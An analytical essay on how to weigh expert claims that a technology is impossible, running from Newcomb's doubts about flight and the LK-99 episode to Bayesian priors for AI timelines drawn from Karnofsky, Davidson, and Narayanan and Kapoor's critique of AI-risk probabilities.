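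Rutherford may not have believed what he said. According to Backreaction, the historian John Jenkin argues that Rutherford knew neutrons might one day release nuclear energy, and deliberately talked the idea down because he feared the weapon that would follow. A Backreaction reader doubted that an ambitious scientist would do this. If Jenkin is right, Rutherford's famous dismissal is very weak evidence of how well physicists judge feasibility.

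The worst reasoning among these examples is in a New York Times editorial from October 1903. IFLScience's *The New York Times Said Machines Wouldn't Fly For A Million Years* reprints the passage. The writer supposed that evolution needed a thousand years to turn a bird with rudimentary wings into a good flier, and ten thousand if the bird had no wings. He then estimated that mathematicians and mechanics would need one million to ten million years to build a flying machine. Evolution has no designers, so its pace, which he had only guessed, doesn't show how fast designers can work.

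The physicist Lord Kelvin also appears often in these collections, for several remarks against flying machines. In the forum discussion *The Wright Flyer*, Mr. Miskatonic could find a stated source for only one of them. The Nature report has a better-documented story about Kelvin. Around 1907 he still refused to accept that radioactive atoms turn into other elements. When a colleague suggested he read the evidence, he replied that he had read Rutherford's book and remained unconvinced.

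### Dismissals that were right

Newcomb's 1901 article also contains dismissals that have held up. He pointed out that mathematicians had tried for thousands of years to construct a square equal in area to a given circle, using only a compass and straightedge, until they proved that nobody could. He also sided with the scientists who had laughed at a Congress-funded attempt to make it rain in Texas by setting off dynamite in the sky. He argued that explosions could no more bring moist air to a dry field than they could raise the tide in New York Harbor. Cloud seeding, developed in the 1940s, uses a different method and needs suitable clouds to begin with.

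Perpetual motion is the standard example. For centuries, inventors have proposed machines that do work without using up energy. Physicists have dismissed them all, and none has worked.

A more recent example is LK-99, a compound of lead, copper, phosphorus and oxygen. In July 2023 a group of South Korean researchers claimed that it carried electricity without resistance at room temperature and ordinary pressure. Many physicists were doubtful from the start. Within about a month other laboratories had failed to reproduce the result and had traced the sudden drop in resistance to an impurity, copper sulphide. The doubters were right about LK-99, but few of them had claimed that no material could ever carry electricity without resistance under those conditions.

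Popular collections leave out dismissals like these, so a collection's length is little evidence of how often experts' dismissals are wrong. Forty embarrassing quotations could come from a total of eighty confident dismissals or forty thousand. A reader of *Overconfident Pessimism* also noted that some of the quotations weren't forecasts. Someone who saw little demand for computers in 1943 may have meant the computers of that time, and may have been right about them.

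Newcomb expected critics to recite the names of philosophers who had wrongly called things impossible. He replied that past wonders don't make it likely that people will achieve a wonder "long sought and never found". His reasoning was sound, even though he was wrong about flight. *Historical Perspective*, a page on a website named after Bessler's wheel, an alleged perpetual-motion machine, now reprints his sentence on flying as an example of expert error. If his mistake were a good reason to believe in aeroplanes before 1903, it would be an equally good reason to believe in the wheel.

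### Sorting the grounds by strength

The grounds for calling a technology impossible differ in how many ways of building it they rule out. A critic can be right about a fact that rules out only one way.

The strongest ground for calling a technology impossible is that it conflicts with a well-tested law, because the law also applies to designs nobody has thought of yet. A physicist doesn't have to find the fault in a particular perpetual-motion machine to know it won't work. In *Futuristic Physicists?*, on Do the Math, the physicist Tom Murphy argues that we can trust such laws more than people could two centuries ago, when physicists were still discovering what happens at everyday sizes and energies. The open questions now concern distances of 10⁻¹⁸ metres or the whole cosmos, so a surprise is less likely to be useful to an engineer.

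When someone cites a law to show that a technology is impossible, the most common mistake is to cite a sound law that doesn't rule out the goal. For example, computer scientists can prove that a problem such as predicting how proteins fold is extremely hard in the worst case. The problem might still be solved well in practice, because biologists want good answers for the proteins that exist and can tolerate an occasional error.

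The next ground is a calculation that the available means fall short. Newcomb made this kind of case against the aeroplane. Doubling every dimension of a flying machine multiplies its weight by eight (2³) but its wing area by only four (2²), so each square metre of wing has to hold up twice as much. Newcomb concluded that the smallest machine would be the first to succeed, and that a watchmaker would build it to carry an insect.

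The arithmetic is correct, but the conclusion doesn't follow. A wing's lift grows with the square of its speed, so the doubled machine can fly if it goes about 1.4 times as fast. That takes a more powerful engine for its weight, so Newcomb needed figures for real engines to find the largest machine that could fly, and his article has none. He also assumed that the wings would be stiff metal sheets. He wanted a metal so light that a sheet 20 metres square and a millimetre thick would weigh no more than a ton, yet would be as stiff as a board. Aluminium comes close to meeting the weight limit. The stiffness was a greater obstacle, but the Wrights didn't need a stiff sheet, because they stretched cloth over a wooden frame and braced it with wire.

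Newcomb did much better with balloons in the same article. He calculated that an airship would need a thousand times the bulk of a train carrying the same load and would meet a hundred times the air resistance. He therefore predicted, correctly, that airships would never become ordinary carriers of passengers and freight. This calculation covered every design, because anything that floats must displace its own weight of air.

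The size of the shortfall also matters. A reader of Muehlhauser's post suggested that people can safely rule out travel at close to the speed of light in the near future. A single kilogram moving at nine-tenths of the speed of light carries about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ joules, the energy of about 28 million tons of TNT. An engineer's finding that a battery is half as good as it needs to be may be out of date in ten years, but improving rockets by a few per cent a year will not close the gap to a starship.

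"No known method" is a much weaker ground, since it depends on how well the speaker has searched. In the 1903 passage that Futility Closet's *Second Thoughts* (2024) reprints, Newcomb asked how an aeroplane could ever stop. Only its speed held it up, so once it slowed down it would fall "a dead mass", and he thought no inventor had yet put a solution on paper. He came close to one when he noticed that the pilot could tilt the wings more steeply. He objected that this would increase the air resistance, but a pilot about to land wants more resistance. By then the Wrights had been landing gliders on sand for three years.

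The weakest ground for calling a technology impossible is that one proposed method fails, as with Rutherford's proton beam and LK-99. This objection is often the best established, because somebody has done the experiment, but it doesn't rule out other methods. Clarke's first law relies on the speaker's age instead, but Newcomb was 66 both when he was right about squaring the circle and when he was wrong about the aeroplane.

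### When one route fails

Gwern Branwen argues in *Technology Forecasting* that critics habitually confuse one way of reaching a goal with the goal itself. They picture a design in which every part depends on the others, find a part that won't work, and conclude that nobody will reach the goal. This is useful criticism of the design, but the technology can still succeed if any other design works. Anyone who told the Wright brothers that their machine would never fly like a bird was correct, but people now fly with balloons, propellers, jets, rockets and rotors, none of which resembles a bird's wing.

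Wilbur Wright reasoned this way. In a 1909 legal deposition quoted in Smithsonian Education's *The Wright Brothers*, he recalled that people used flight as "the standard of impossibility". The brothers had hope because thousands of animals with very dissimilar bodies could fly.

Suppose five groups of engineers are each trying a different route to the same goal. Each route has a 10 per cent chance of working within the forecast's horizon, independently of the others. The chance that all five fail is 0.9⁵, or 0.59, so the chance that at least one works is about 41 per cent. If a critic then proves one route hopeless, the chance that at least one of the other four works is 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34 per cent, which is only seven points lower.

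But real routes are rarely independent. Five designs for a long-range electric airliner might all need a battery several times lighter than any on sale. In the table below, each route still has a 10 per cent chance overall, but none can work unless someone overcomes the shared obstacle.

| Chance of overcoming the shared obstacle | Chance of each route after that | Chance that at least one works |
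|---|---|---|
| 100 per cent (no obstacle) | 10 per cent | 41 per cent |
| 50 per cent | 20 per cent | 34 per cent |
| 25 per cent | 40 per cent | 23 per cent |
| 10 per cent | 100 per cent | 10 per cent |

In the last row the five routes are no better than one, because everything depends on the battery. A shared obstacle also makes each failure more informative. Suppose one route fails in the row with 25 per cent, and nobody knows why. The battery may be to blame, so the chance of overcoming that obstacle falls from 25 to about 17 per cent. The chance that at least one of the other four routes works is then about 15 per cent, down from 23 for all five. A critic who wants to show that a goal is impossible should therefore look for whatever all the routes need. Newcomb rightly called the ratio of strength to weight the kernel of the difficulty, but he misjudged how hard it was to improve.

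Branwen accepts that some goals depend on a step that can't be bypassed. One of his examples is iterated embryo selection, a proposal to breed many generations of human embryos in a laboratory. It requires turning stem cells into eggs and sperm, and he thinks there is probably only one effective way to do that. He expects a rival approach that started later, building a genome from scratch, to arrive sooner because chemists have many ways to join DNA.

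He also warns against treating optional steps as necessary. A critic of cryonics, the freezing of the dead in the hope of reviving them later, might give a 10 per cent chance to each of four conditions and multiply them to get 0.01 per cent. Two of the conditions might be that the patient dies in a hospital and that the storage company never goes bankrupt. Neither is necessary, because patients who die elsewhere can still be frozen in time, and patients can stay frozen after a bankruptcy. A sound disproof would show that the information in a brain is lost within minutes or hours of death. Multiplying the probabilities is right only when every step is necessary, as with the four claims inside a forecast.

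I think Branwen makes the general case sound stronger than it is. His best historical examples are the Manhattan Project and Apollo, which could pursue several routes at once because money was not a constraint. Most fields can afford only one or two at a time, so trying them all takes longer. His examples are also mostly goals that people reached. People tried many ways to square the circle over two thousand years, and all of them failed because it is provably impossible.

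### An unknown future and a minimum of fifty years

Some experts say a technology is at least fifty years away instead of calling it impossible. In 2012 Muehlhauser described talking with leading scientists, many of them in computer science, who readily agreed that the future is very hard to predict and then immediately told him, confidently, that some difficult technology was more than fifty years away. He argued that nobody can hold both views. Someone who knows little about when a technology will arrive should widen the range of possible dates in both directions, but a firm minimum rules out the earlier dates.

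Suppose a scientist knows only that a technology will take between 5 and 500 years, and considers every doubling of the wait equally likely. Her midpoint is then fifty years, because it is ten times 5 and a tenth of 500, so she should give a 50 per cent chance to an earlier arrival. If she also thinks it as likely as not that the technology never arrives, that chance falls to 25 per cent. She can therefore say that it will *probably* take more than fifty years. But saying "at least fifty years" without qualification suggests that the chance of an earlier arrival is perhaps 5 per cent or less. To justify that, she would need evidence about the obstacles, or a base rate showing that few such proposals succeed.

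Muehlhauser at first accused the scientists of overconfidence. A reader asked how he could know that without counting the pessimistic predictions that had come true. He agreed that he couldn't, removed the accusation and added a footnote to explain the change. He kept the charge of inconsistency, which can be judged without a track record because it concerns two things the same person says in one conversation.

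Muehlhauser's post had quoted a remark by Yudkowsky that flight and atomic energy looked fifty years off or impossible when they were a hundred years away, and still looked that way when they were five years away. A reader complained that these examples were cherry-picked, so Muehlhauser made another change to the post, adding the moon landing as a counterexample. In 1964, five years before the first landing, people correctly thought it was a few years off.

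The two kinds of case differ in what was still missing. Muehlhauser borrowed a distinction between insight and grind from the researchers Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala. Grind is a large amount of familiar work, which managers can estimate fairly well, and insight is an idea nobody has had yet. By 1964 the moon programme needed mostly grind, whereas in 1933 atomic power still needed the discovery of fission. An expert can defend a minimum date if she can list the remaining work and say how long each part takes. For problems that need insight, another reader suggested checking whether experts have solved the easier problems they would expect to solve first. Mathematicians, for example, have reason to think the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, is far from being proved, because they can't yet prove such easier results.

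Careful people sometimes set minimums they can't support. Muehlhauser suspected that Wright did so because he was "zoomed in" on the difficulties and treated his ignorance of a solution as knowledge that the solution was remote. One reader thought scientists were playing the serious skeptic, a role that suits both "we know very little about the future" and "it's fifty years off." A suggested remedy is to imagine being asked, twenty years from now, how the technology came about. Another reader had tried this and said it never gave him a new idea.

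### How much should incredulity count?

An expert may find an idea absurd and give no further reason. To weigh that reaction, a reader needs a likelihood ratio, which requires a record of how experts judged ideas that failed as well as ideas that succeeded.

Murphy asked physics professors at a handful of leading American universities, along with graduate students and undergraduates, when people would achieve twenty feats from science fiction. The answers ranged from "within 50 years" to less than a 1 per cent chance of ever happening. Among the professors, 96 per cent thought travel through wormholes unlikely ever to happen and 92 per cent said the same of time travel, but only 8 per cent said so of fusion power and 10 per cent of capable household robots. The professors dismissed about eleven of the twenty ideas, the graduate students seven and the undergraduates three.

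So physicists don't reject every strange idea, and they are most skeptical of those that conflict with known physics. We can't yet use the survey to check whether they are right, because almost none of the outcomes are known. Murphy also didn't ask respondents for their grounds, and several questions mix physics with cost (jetpacks exist, but he asked about daily use). The respondents chose to take part, and he admits he may have made "rookie mistakes" in the design. The longer dates also seem more like moods than estimates. As one of his readers complained, the typical professor expected fusion power within 500 years but a colony on Mars only after 5,000.

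Without real data, made-up figures can still show how the calculation works. Suppose that 60 per cent of the technologies that later arrived had once seemed absurd to experts, and that 90 per cent of those that never arrived had seemed absurd too. The likelihood ratio is 0.6/0.9, or two thirds. Suppose also that a reader gives a technology a 20 per cent chance of arriving, or odds of 1 to 4, and then learns that experts find it absurd. Multiplying the odds by two thirds gives 1 to 6, or a probability of about 14 per cent.

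These rates are only illustrative, and nobody has measured them well. With these figures, learning that experts did not find a proposal absurd would change a reader's estimate more than learning that they did. That happens with 40 per cent of the successes and 10 per cent of the failures, a ratio of 4, which would raise the same reader's estimate of success from 20 to 50 per cent.

The 60 per cent also limits how far the feeling of absurdity can lower the probability. Even if every failure had seemed absurd, the ratio would be 0.6, which would lower a probability of 20 per cent only to 13. Lowering it to 1 per cent requires a ratio of about 0.04, and for that the expert has to name a law or show a calculation.

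## Turn the sense of strangeness into a starting probability

The last worked example started from an assumed 20 per cent chance that a technology would arrive, then adjusted it for experts' disbelief. With a real forecast, the starting figure often matters more than the adjustment, and people who call a forecast "too wild" are often disagreeing about the starting figure without saying so.

### The simple view behind "too wild"

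In *Forecasting transformative AI* (2021), Karnofsky proposed that people who find a claim too wild but can't name a flaw in it usually have in mind a simple view of the matter that makes the claim look very unlikely. If a founder says her start-up will be the next Google, listeners think of the huge number of start-ups that won't be. If someone says college will be obsolete in ten years, they think of the hundreds of years it has lasted. The simple view may leave out a lot, but it supplies a starting probability, or prior. Whoever makes the claim then has to show what is different this time, and a lower prior calls for more evidence.

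Karnofsky needed such a method because his own claims sounded wild, at first even to him. He was forecasting transformative AI, and in particular AI that could do all the human work that advances science and technology. He gave it more than a 10 per cent chance of arriving by 2036, about 50 per cent by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100. Then he looked for simple views that made these figures seem too high. (For most of them he relied on reports by Open Philanthropy, which he helped to run, so he was not a neutral judge of their quality.)

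### How few centuries can be the most important

Karnofsky's larger thesis was that this may be the most important century in history, and the obvious objection is that only one century can be. People have existed for between 50,000 and 5 million years, or 500 to 50,000 centuries, depending on who counts as human. If the future is as long as the past, a century picked at random has a chance of between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000 of being the most important. If civilization lasts for billions of years, as Karnofsky thought it might, the chance is below 1 in 10 million. Karnofsky put the chance for this century at 15 to 30 per cent. The philosopher William MacAskill made a similar argument to the objection in *Are We Living at the Hinge of History?*, and Karnofsky admitted that the objection came close to his own biggest doubt.

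He replied that our century is a poor example of a random one. If people have billions of years ahead of them, everyone alive today is among the very first, and what the first generations do can affect all later ones. He thought a 10 per cent chance was reasonable for somebody launching a stable, galaxy-wide civilization within the next 10,000 years. Spread evenly over those 100 centuries, that gives each century a chance of about 1 in 1,000.

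This is still a long way from his claim. A reader needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 180 to move from 1 in 1,000 to 15 per cent, and about 430 to reach 30 per cent. Karnofsky pointed out that the world economy has grown more in the last two centuries than in all earlier history, that science may have advanced more in the last five centuries than in all the time before, and that programmable computers are less than a century old. These facts overlap because they all stem from the same burst of industry and science, so multiplying their likelihood ratios as if they were independent would overstate the evidence. The facts also fit the twentieth century nearly as well as the twenty-first.

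The objection has a limit too, because it applies only to the conclusion of a chain of claims. Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI arriving this century at two in three. He gave at least a one-in-two chance that humans would then soon stop being the main force in world events, and at least a one-in-two chance that whatever replaced them could build the lasting galactic civilization. Multiplying the three gives at least one chance in six. The prior of 1 in 100,000 counts against this combined figure. It has very little bearing on whether anyone will build transformative AI by 2100, because an invention can transform the world, as the steam engine did, without making its century the most important of all.

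### How long people have been trying

A more direct objection is that researchers have tried to build such machines for decades and failed. In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Tom Davidson (2021), a researcher at Open Philanthropy, worked out how much this should count. He asked about artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he meant programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human and for no more money. He imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956, the year of the Dartmouth conference, which researchers usually treat as the start of their field. Each year this person learns only how much effort has gone into AI and whether anyone has built AGI yet. Davidson asked what she should expect.

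Davidson began with a method that the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace used for the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow. Treat each year as a trial with the same unknown chance of success, and let *p* be the probability she gives to success in the very first year. We can express *p* as a record of imaginary trials from before 1956, with one success in 1/*p* attempts. If *p* is 1/300, for example, she starts as though she had seen one success and 299 failures. Each real failure adds one more attempt to the record. After *n* failed years there has been one success in 1/*p* + *n* attempts, so the probability of success next year is

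1 / (1/*p* + *n*)

The chance that next year fails is therefore (1/*p* + *n* − 1) / (1/*p* + *n*). For the year after that, the top and the bottom of the fraction are both larger by one, so the new top is the same as the old bottom. When we multiply the fractions for *m* years in a row, everything cancels except the first top and the last bottom. This gives the chance that all *m* years fail, and subtracting it from 1 gives the chance of success within *m* years:

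*m* / (1/*p* − 1 + *n* + *m*)

In 2021 she had 65 failed years behind her and 15 to come before the end of 2036. Laplace's own rule sets *p* at 1/2, which gives 15/81, or about 19 per cent. But with *p* at 1/2, she would have started with a probability of 10/11, or 91 per cent, that AGI would arrive within the first ten years. Counting in months would have raised this to 120/121. Davidson rejected the rule because everyone knows that ambitious research projects hardly ever succeed in their first year. He preferred a *p* of 1/300, which gives 15/379, or about 4 per cent.

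He got 1/300 from several reference classes, and he called the arguments from all of them fairly weak:

- Scientific fields that set out to build something ambitious have often succeeded. His 11 examples took a median of 75 years. Since he had picked successes, he marked this down to a 25 per cent chance within a century, which corresponds to a *p* of 1/300.
- Very few technologies have transformed work and society. Counting two such events, he concluded that *p* should be below 1/130.
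- Scientists were trying to build perhaps ten transformative technologies in 2020, and nobody should expect several of them to arrive in a decade. This suggested a *p* below 1/100.
- Mathematicians have resolved notable conjectures at a rate of about 1 in 170 a year. He had the best data for this class but thought it the least relevant.

He ended with a range from 1/1,000 to 1/100. The choice of *p* matters far more than the failures do. After 65 years of failure, a starting *p* of 1/2 falls to 1/67, but one of 1/300 falls only to 1/365, because someone who expected a long wait isn't surprised by 65 years of it. So the long record of failure is a good reason not to be very confident that AGI will arrive soon, but it does little to justify a probability near zero. Anyone who puts the chance by 2036 at 1 per cent must have thought from the outset that AGI would probably take many centuries.

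Some people reply that humanity has been trying to automate its work since the first cities. If the count starts in 5000 BC and every year is an equal trial, the chance by 2036 falls to about 0.2 per cent. But a year in the Bronze Age was far less likely to produce a thinking machine than 1990 was. When Davidson weighted each year by its economic growth or technological progress, the 7,000 years before 1956 counted as only 139 to 220 trials, and the chance by 2036 was about 3 per cent.

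### Why his best guess was 8 per cent

The isolated person also knows how much effort went into each year. Davidson's second count therefore defined a trial as a 1 per cent increase in all the work AI researchers had ever done. American research overall had grown by about 4.3 per cent a year, and the number of AI papers by about 11 per cent. At those rates, a year of AI research contains about two and a half times as many trials as a year in a typical field. So the 65 failed years count as about 162 typical years and the 15 to come as about 38, and the formula gives 38/499, or just under 8 per cent.

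His third count treated each 1 per cent increase in the largest amount of computation anyone had used to develop an AI system as a trial. On his assumptions, that amount doubled about 59 times between 1956 and 2020. It would double another 11 times by 2036 if developers then spent $100 million on their largest system, or 21 times if they spent $100 billion. To compare computation with research, he used an OpenAI finding that better methods had cut the computation needed for one image-recognition test 44-fold in seven years. He took this to mean that doubling the research was worth about five doublings of computation. This gave a probability of about 10 per cent by 2036. He raised it to 15 per cent after adding guesses, which he described as highly speculative, about how much computation a brain performs in 30 years and how much evolution needed to produce one.

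Davidson gave each of the three counts 30 per cent of the weight and left 10 per cent for the possibility that AGI is impossible. Since 0.3 × (4 + 8 + 15) is about 8, his best guess was 8 per cent. His other adjustments nearly cancelled out. For instance, he gave some weight to starting the count in 2000, when computers as powerful as a brain first became affordable, and he reduced the weight of any rule that implied AGI was likely before 2020. The estimate ranged from 1 per cent under his most cautious choices to 18 per cent under his boldest. For 2100, his best guess was 20 per cent, with a range from 5 to 35.

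### The same sum in 2026

By 2026, 70 years have passed without success, and only ten remain before the end of 2036. The table shows how this affects the count by calendar years.

| First-year probability | By 2036, seen from 2021 | By 2036, seen from 2026 | By 2041, seen from 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 19 per cent | 12 per cent | 17 per cent |
| 1/100 | 8 per cent | 6 per cent | 8 per cent |
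| 1/300 | 4.0 per cent | 2.6 per cent | 3.9 per cent |
| 1/1,000 | 1.4 per cent | 0.9 per cent | 1.4 per cent |

The chance by 2036 falls by a third in every row, but almost all of the fall comes from having fewer years left. Over a new 15-year period, five more failures hardly change the probability unless *p* was very high. If research has kept growing at 11 per cent a year, counting by research effort gives about 5 per cent by 2036, down from 8. Davidson calculated in advance that his combined estimate would fall from 8 to 4.6 per cent if nobody had built AGI by 2025.

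The count by computation is harder to update. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in 2023 that training GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million. Developers had therefore already reached the spending that Davidson's cautious path allowed for 2036, and his method now counts each increase along the way as a failure. But his path to $100 billion now looks more likely, and it would add many more trials.

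All of these figures leave out what AI systems can do. Davidson excluded that on purpose because he wanted a starting point to which readers could add evidence about actual progress. He acknowledged that this made his 2021 estimates for the next few years too high, since the best systems at the time were plainly not close to AGI. By the same logic, his figures will be too low whenever systems are close to AGI.

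Other objections concern the method itself. A real project doesn't have the same chance of success every year, and AGI in 1957 was surely less likely than AGI in 1990. Davidson also tried models in which researchers have to complete several separate steps. These models gave much lower chances for the early decades, but by 2020 they agreed with the simple model to within a factor of two, as long as they didn't assume how many steps remained. A LessWrong commenter on Epoch AI's explainer, *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), rejected *p* altogether. He thought that AI research had no clear first trial, that nobody could give a trial a sensible probability, and that the method was "useless". The explainer doesn't help, because it gives *p* itself as 4 per cent. He is right that there was no clear first trial. But anyone who says that AGI is unlikely this century is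 also relying on some view of how hard such projects are, and using *p* at least makes that view explicit.

Davidson proposed the test that would help most, but didn't run it. Someone would collect technologies that seemed crazy when people predicted them between 1850 and 1920, count how many arrived, and check whether his formula would have given them sensible odds.

Karnofsky concluded that Davidson's figures were lower than his own, "but not much lower", and that he therefore didn't need an enormous amount of further evidence. This is true for 2036, where moving from Davidson's 8 per cent to Karnofsky's 10 takes a likelihood ratio of only 1.3. But moving from 13 to 50 per cent for 2060 takes a ratio of nearly 7, and moving from 20 per cent to two thirds for 2100 takes 8. Only a good argument can supply a ratio of 8.

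### How fast economies have grown

People also find transformative AI too wild because the world doesn't change that fast. The world economy has grown by a few per cent a year for two centuries, and Karnofsky thought that AI able to do all research could raise that to 100 per cent or more. If anything like that were near, growth should arguably be speeding up already, but in the most developed countries it had been slowing down. Karnofsky found this argument reasonable, and it made him especially doubtful of forecasts of transformative AI by 2036.

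He answered that two centuries are a small part of economic history, and that over thousands of years growth has mostly accelerated. David Roodman, another Open Philanthropy researcher, fitted a curve to the whole record in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, and according to Karnofsky it implies explosive growth sometime between 2043 and 2065. In such a model, a larger population produces more ideas, which make it possible to feed still more people, so each doubling of the economy takes less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes 100 years and each later one takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many doublings fit into 200 years. No real economy can do that, so the date only marks where the curve stops applying.

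Growth has also failed to follow the curve since about 1800. Karnofsky suggested this could be a "blip". The loop broke when greater wealth stopped leading people to have more children, and machines that produce ideas could restore it. But he warned readers not to rely on the projection, and a second report by Davidson, *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, was more cautious still. It defined explosive growth as more than 30 per cent a year and concluded that both explosive growth and stagnation were plausible.

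Steady growth is also strange if it goes on long enough. At 2 per cent a year, the economy would be about 10⁶⁹ times its present size in 8,000 years, so Karnofsky is right that today's growth has to end. But it could end in any of the next 80 centuries, and the argument gives no special reason to pick this century.

People have drawn such curves before. In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) describe how the historian Henry Adams saw coal output doubling regularly and extended the pattern to technology and thought. In 1909 he predicted that progress would look like "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Theodore Modis, a persistent critic of Kurzweil, objects that anything growing under competition eventually levels off, following an S-shaped curve that looks exponential until about its midpoint. But his own curves have missed too. In 2005 he expected internet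 use to level off at around 72 per cent, but in the United States it has since passed 90.

The economists' objections are stronger because they concern the mechanism. In a model by the economist Charles Jones, which Davidson also uses, the yearly growth rate of technology is

δ × *L* × *A*^(φ − 1)

where *A* is the level of technology, *L* is the number of researchers, δ is a constant, and φ measures how much past discoveries help with new ones. In the twentieth century the number of researchers rose exponentially while growth stayed roughly constant, so φ must be below 1. This means that each further per cent of progress takes more researchers than the last. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated in 2020 that the productivity of research halves about every 13 years, so a country has to double its researchers every 13 years just to keep growing at the same rate.

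If AI systems can do research, *L* no longer depends on the number of people. It can grow as fast as firms can build and pay for computers. Growth then speeds up if and only if *L* rises faster than *A*^(1 − φ). The finding about research productivity therefore supports both sides. It explains why growth has been slow with human researchers, but it also implies that artificial researchers would have to multiply quickly to speed it up.

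Daron Acemoglu and two colleagues have added that sectors depend on one another, so slow innovation in one holds back the rest. Suppose AI does nine tenths of the work in a research project instantly, and people do the remaining tenth at their old speed. The project finishes only ten times sooner, however good the AI is. The case for explosive growth therefore depends on AI doing practically all the work. Acemoglu also doubts that systems that learn from what people do will surpass them at tasks where success is hard to measure, such as management. In his own estimate, he looked only ten years ahead and found small effects. Fisher and Severini note that other economists, including Anton Korinek, think AI could transform productivity within decades, especially if somebody builds AGI.

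The prior we get from the growth record depends on how much of the record we count. If we borrow a first-year probability of 1/300 and count 200 years without explosive growth, the formula gives a 13 per cent probability of explosive growth by 2100. If we count 10,000 years, it gives 0.7 per cent. Counting 10,000 years treats the early farmers' years as fair tests of whether explosive growth could start, but counting only 200 ignores most of history.

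### A heavy burden of argument

Fisher and Severini, two political scientists at Georgetown University, think that people who predict transformation have not accepted how much they need to prove. They call these people transformationalists and divide them into a strong camp, which holds that transformation is inevitable, and a weak camp, which holds only that it is likely. In their view, anyone who says that AGI is on the horizon has to argue for three things:

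- Intelligence outside biology is possible, and people could recognize it.
- History works in much the same way over the very long term, so that the distant past is a guide to the future.
- Technology will continue to progress exponentially.

They argue that none of these is a technical question that AI researchers are specially qualified to answer. The strong camp must also be certain of all three, which Fisher and Severini consider closer to faith than to science. They add that the belief reinforces itself, because governments and companies that think AGI is inevitable will race to build it first. They concede that the case is not impossible to make, especially in its weaker form.

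Their argument works well against claims of inevitability but much less well against a stated probability. If a reader is undecided about the three claims and gives each an even chance, independently of the others, the probability that all three hold is 1/8, or about 12 per cent, which is low but close to Davidson's figure. His calculation doesn't need all three claims. It assigns a 10 per cent probability to AGI being impossible, and its count by calendar years assumes nothing about exponential progress, although its counts by research and computation do assume that both keep growing.

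Skeptics have to justify their claims too. Fisher and Severini describe some, such as the philosopher Margaret Boden, who think nobody can usefully predict technology over the long term. Someone who believes this may decline to give a probability, but she can't also say that transformative AI this century is very unlikely. Muehlhauser's scientists were inconsistent in the same way when they called the future unknowable and then insisted on a minimum of fifty years.

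### Whether governments should use such numbers

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor go further. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they argue that estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction are of no use to governments. They say that a forecaster can justify a probability to a skeptic in only three ways, and that all three fail for extinction from AI.

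She can count similar past events, as a car insurer does, but nothing in the past resembles extinction by AI. We can't learn from animal extinctions or the industrial revolution whether people will build superintelligent machines or lose control of them. She can also derive the figure from a theory. This works for asteroids, because astronomers have recorded thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to large ones, but nobody has a comparable theory of technology and governance. Otherwise she can only offer her own judgment, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers".

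Those judgments differ widely. The Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in 2022 in which participants spent months trying to persuade each other. The median AI expert put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 per cent, and the median among people with excellent forecasting records was 0.38 per cent. A quarter of the experts said 12 per cent or more, and a quarter of the forecasters gave figures close to zero.

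When forecasters disagree about the probability of a rare disaster, their good records don't settle who is right. If two forecasters know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a figure below 1 per cent, she will overstate a one-in-a-million risk ten-thousandfold. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that detecting this error reliably from her score would take about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule, and about a trillion under another. The rules severely penalise giving too low a probability, so a forecaster who is unsure has a reason to give the higher figure.

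Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should not restrict people's freedom based on such estimates, since citizens are entitled to a justification that reasonable people can't simply reject. One reader objected that if nobody can estimate the risk, they can't be confident in their own claims that restricting AI development would be unnecessary and would probably increase the risk. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that whoever wants to restrict freedom has to justify it. That principle is about how governments should act and doesn't make the risk any smaller.

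They also accept forecasts of AI milestones, provided the outcome is clear, because those events are neither unique nor very rare. So their main argument doesn't apply to Davidson's figures. Part of it is still relevant, since AGI is hard to define and he had to choose among poorly fitting reference classes. These difficulties show in his range of 1 to 18 per cent by 2036, which is too wide to settle a policy but narrow enough to challenge a starting probability of one in a million or 90 per cent.

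### Unlikely because ridiculous

Many people who dismiss AI catastrophe say only that it is ridiculous. A 2023 attempt to formalize that reaction produced a better argument than one might expect. The argument is that people have had more and more of what they want for about 12,000 years, through plagues, wars and famines, and a catastrophe that wiped them out would end that trend. The case for catastrophe consists of clever arguments, and many clever arguments have turned out to be wrong, such as those that capitalism would collapse. People who make the case may also gain donations or status if others believe it. When a clever argument conflicts with a long trend, the trend usually continues.

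One reply is that the trend forms a straight line only on a graph whose time axis counts down to 2047, which makes it the kind of curve that reaches infinity on a fixed date. The trend therefore can't be used to rule out an upheaval, because anyone who trusts it should expect one within decades. Another reply is that nobody could ever observe a record that included human extinction, so its absence from our record is weak evidence. A third is that other trends point toward extinction, since almost every species that ever lived has died out, including every other species of human. But that comparison supports extinction over hundreds of thousands of years and gives no reason to expect it this century.

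The point about clever arguments is sound but easy to misapply. Suppose an argument would make a catastrophe 99 per cent likely if it were correct, and a reader gives it a 20 per cent chance of being correct. If she would otherwise have put the risk at 2 per cent, her estimate should be 0.2 × 0.99 + 0.8 × 0.02, or about 21 per cent. Her doubts about the argument should move her estimate back towards 2 per cent, but not below it.

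### Subtract the strangeness once

After turning strangeness into a low prior, the most common mistake is to count it again. A reader accepts Davidson's 8 per cent, is persuaded by a careful case for AGI by 2036, and then cuts her estimate because the whole thing still sounds like a fantasy. But the prior already accounts for that strangeness. One of Davidson's reference classes was the small number of technologies that have ever transformed society, and he used it because people object that the effects of AGI would be unrealistically large. That objection is one reason his *p* is closer to 1/300 than to 1/50.

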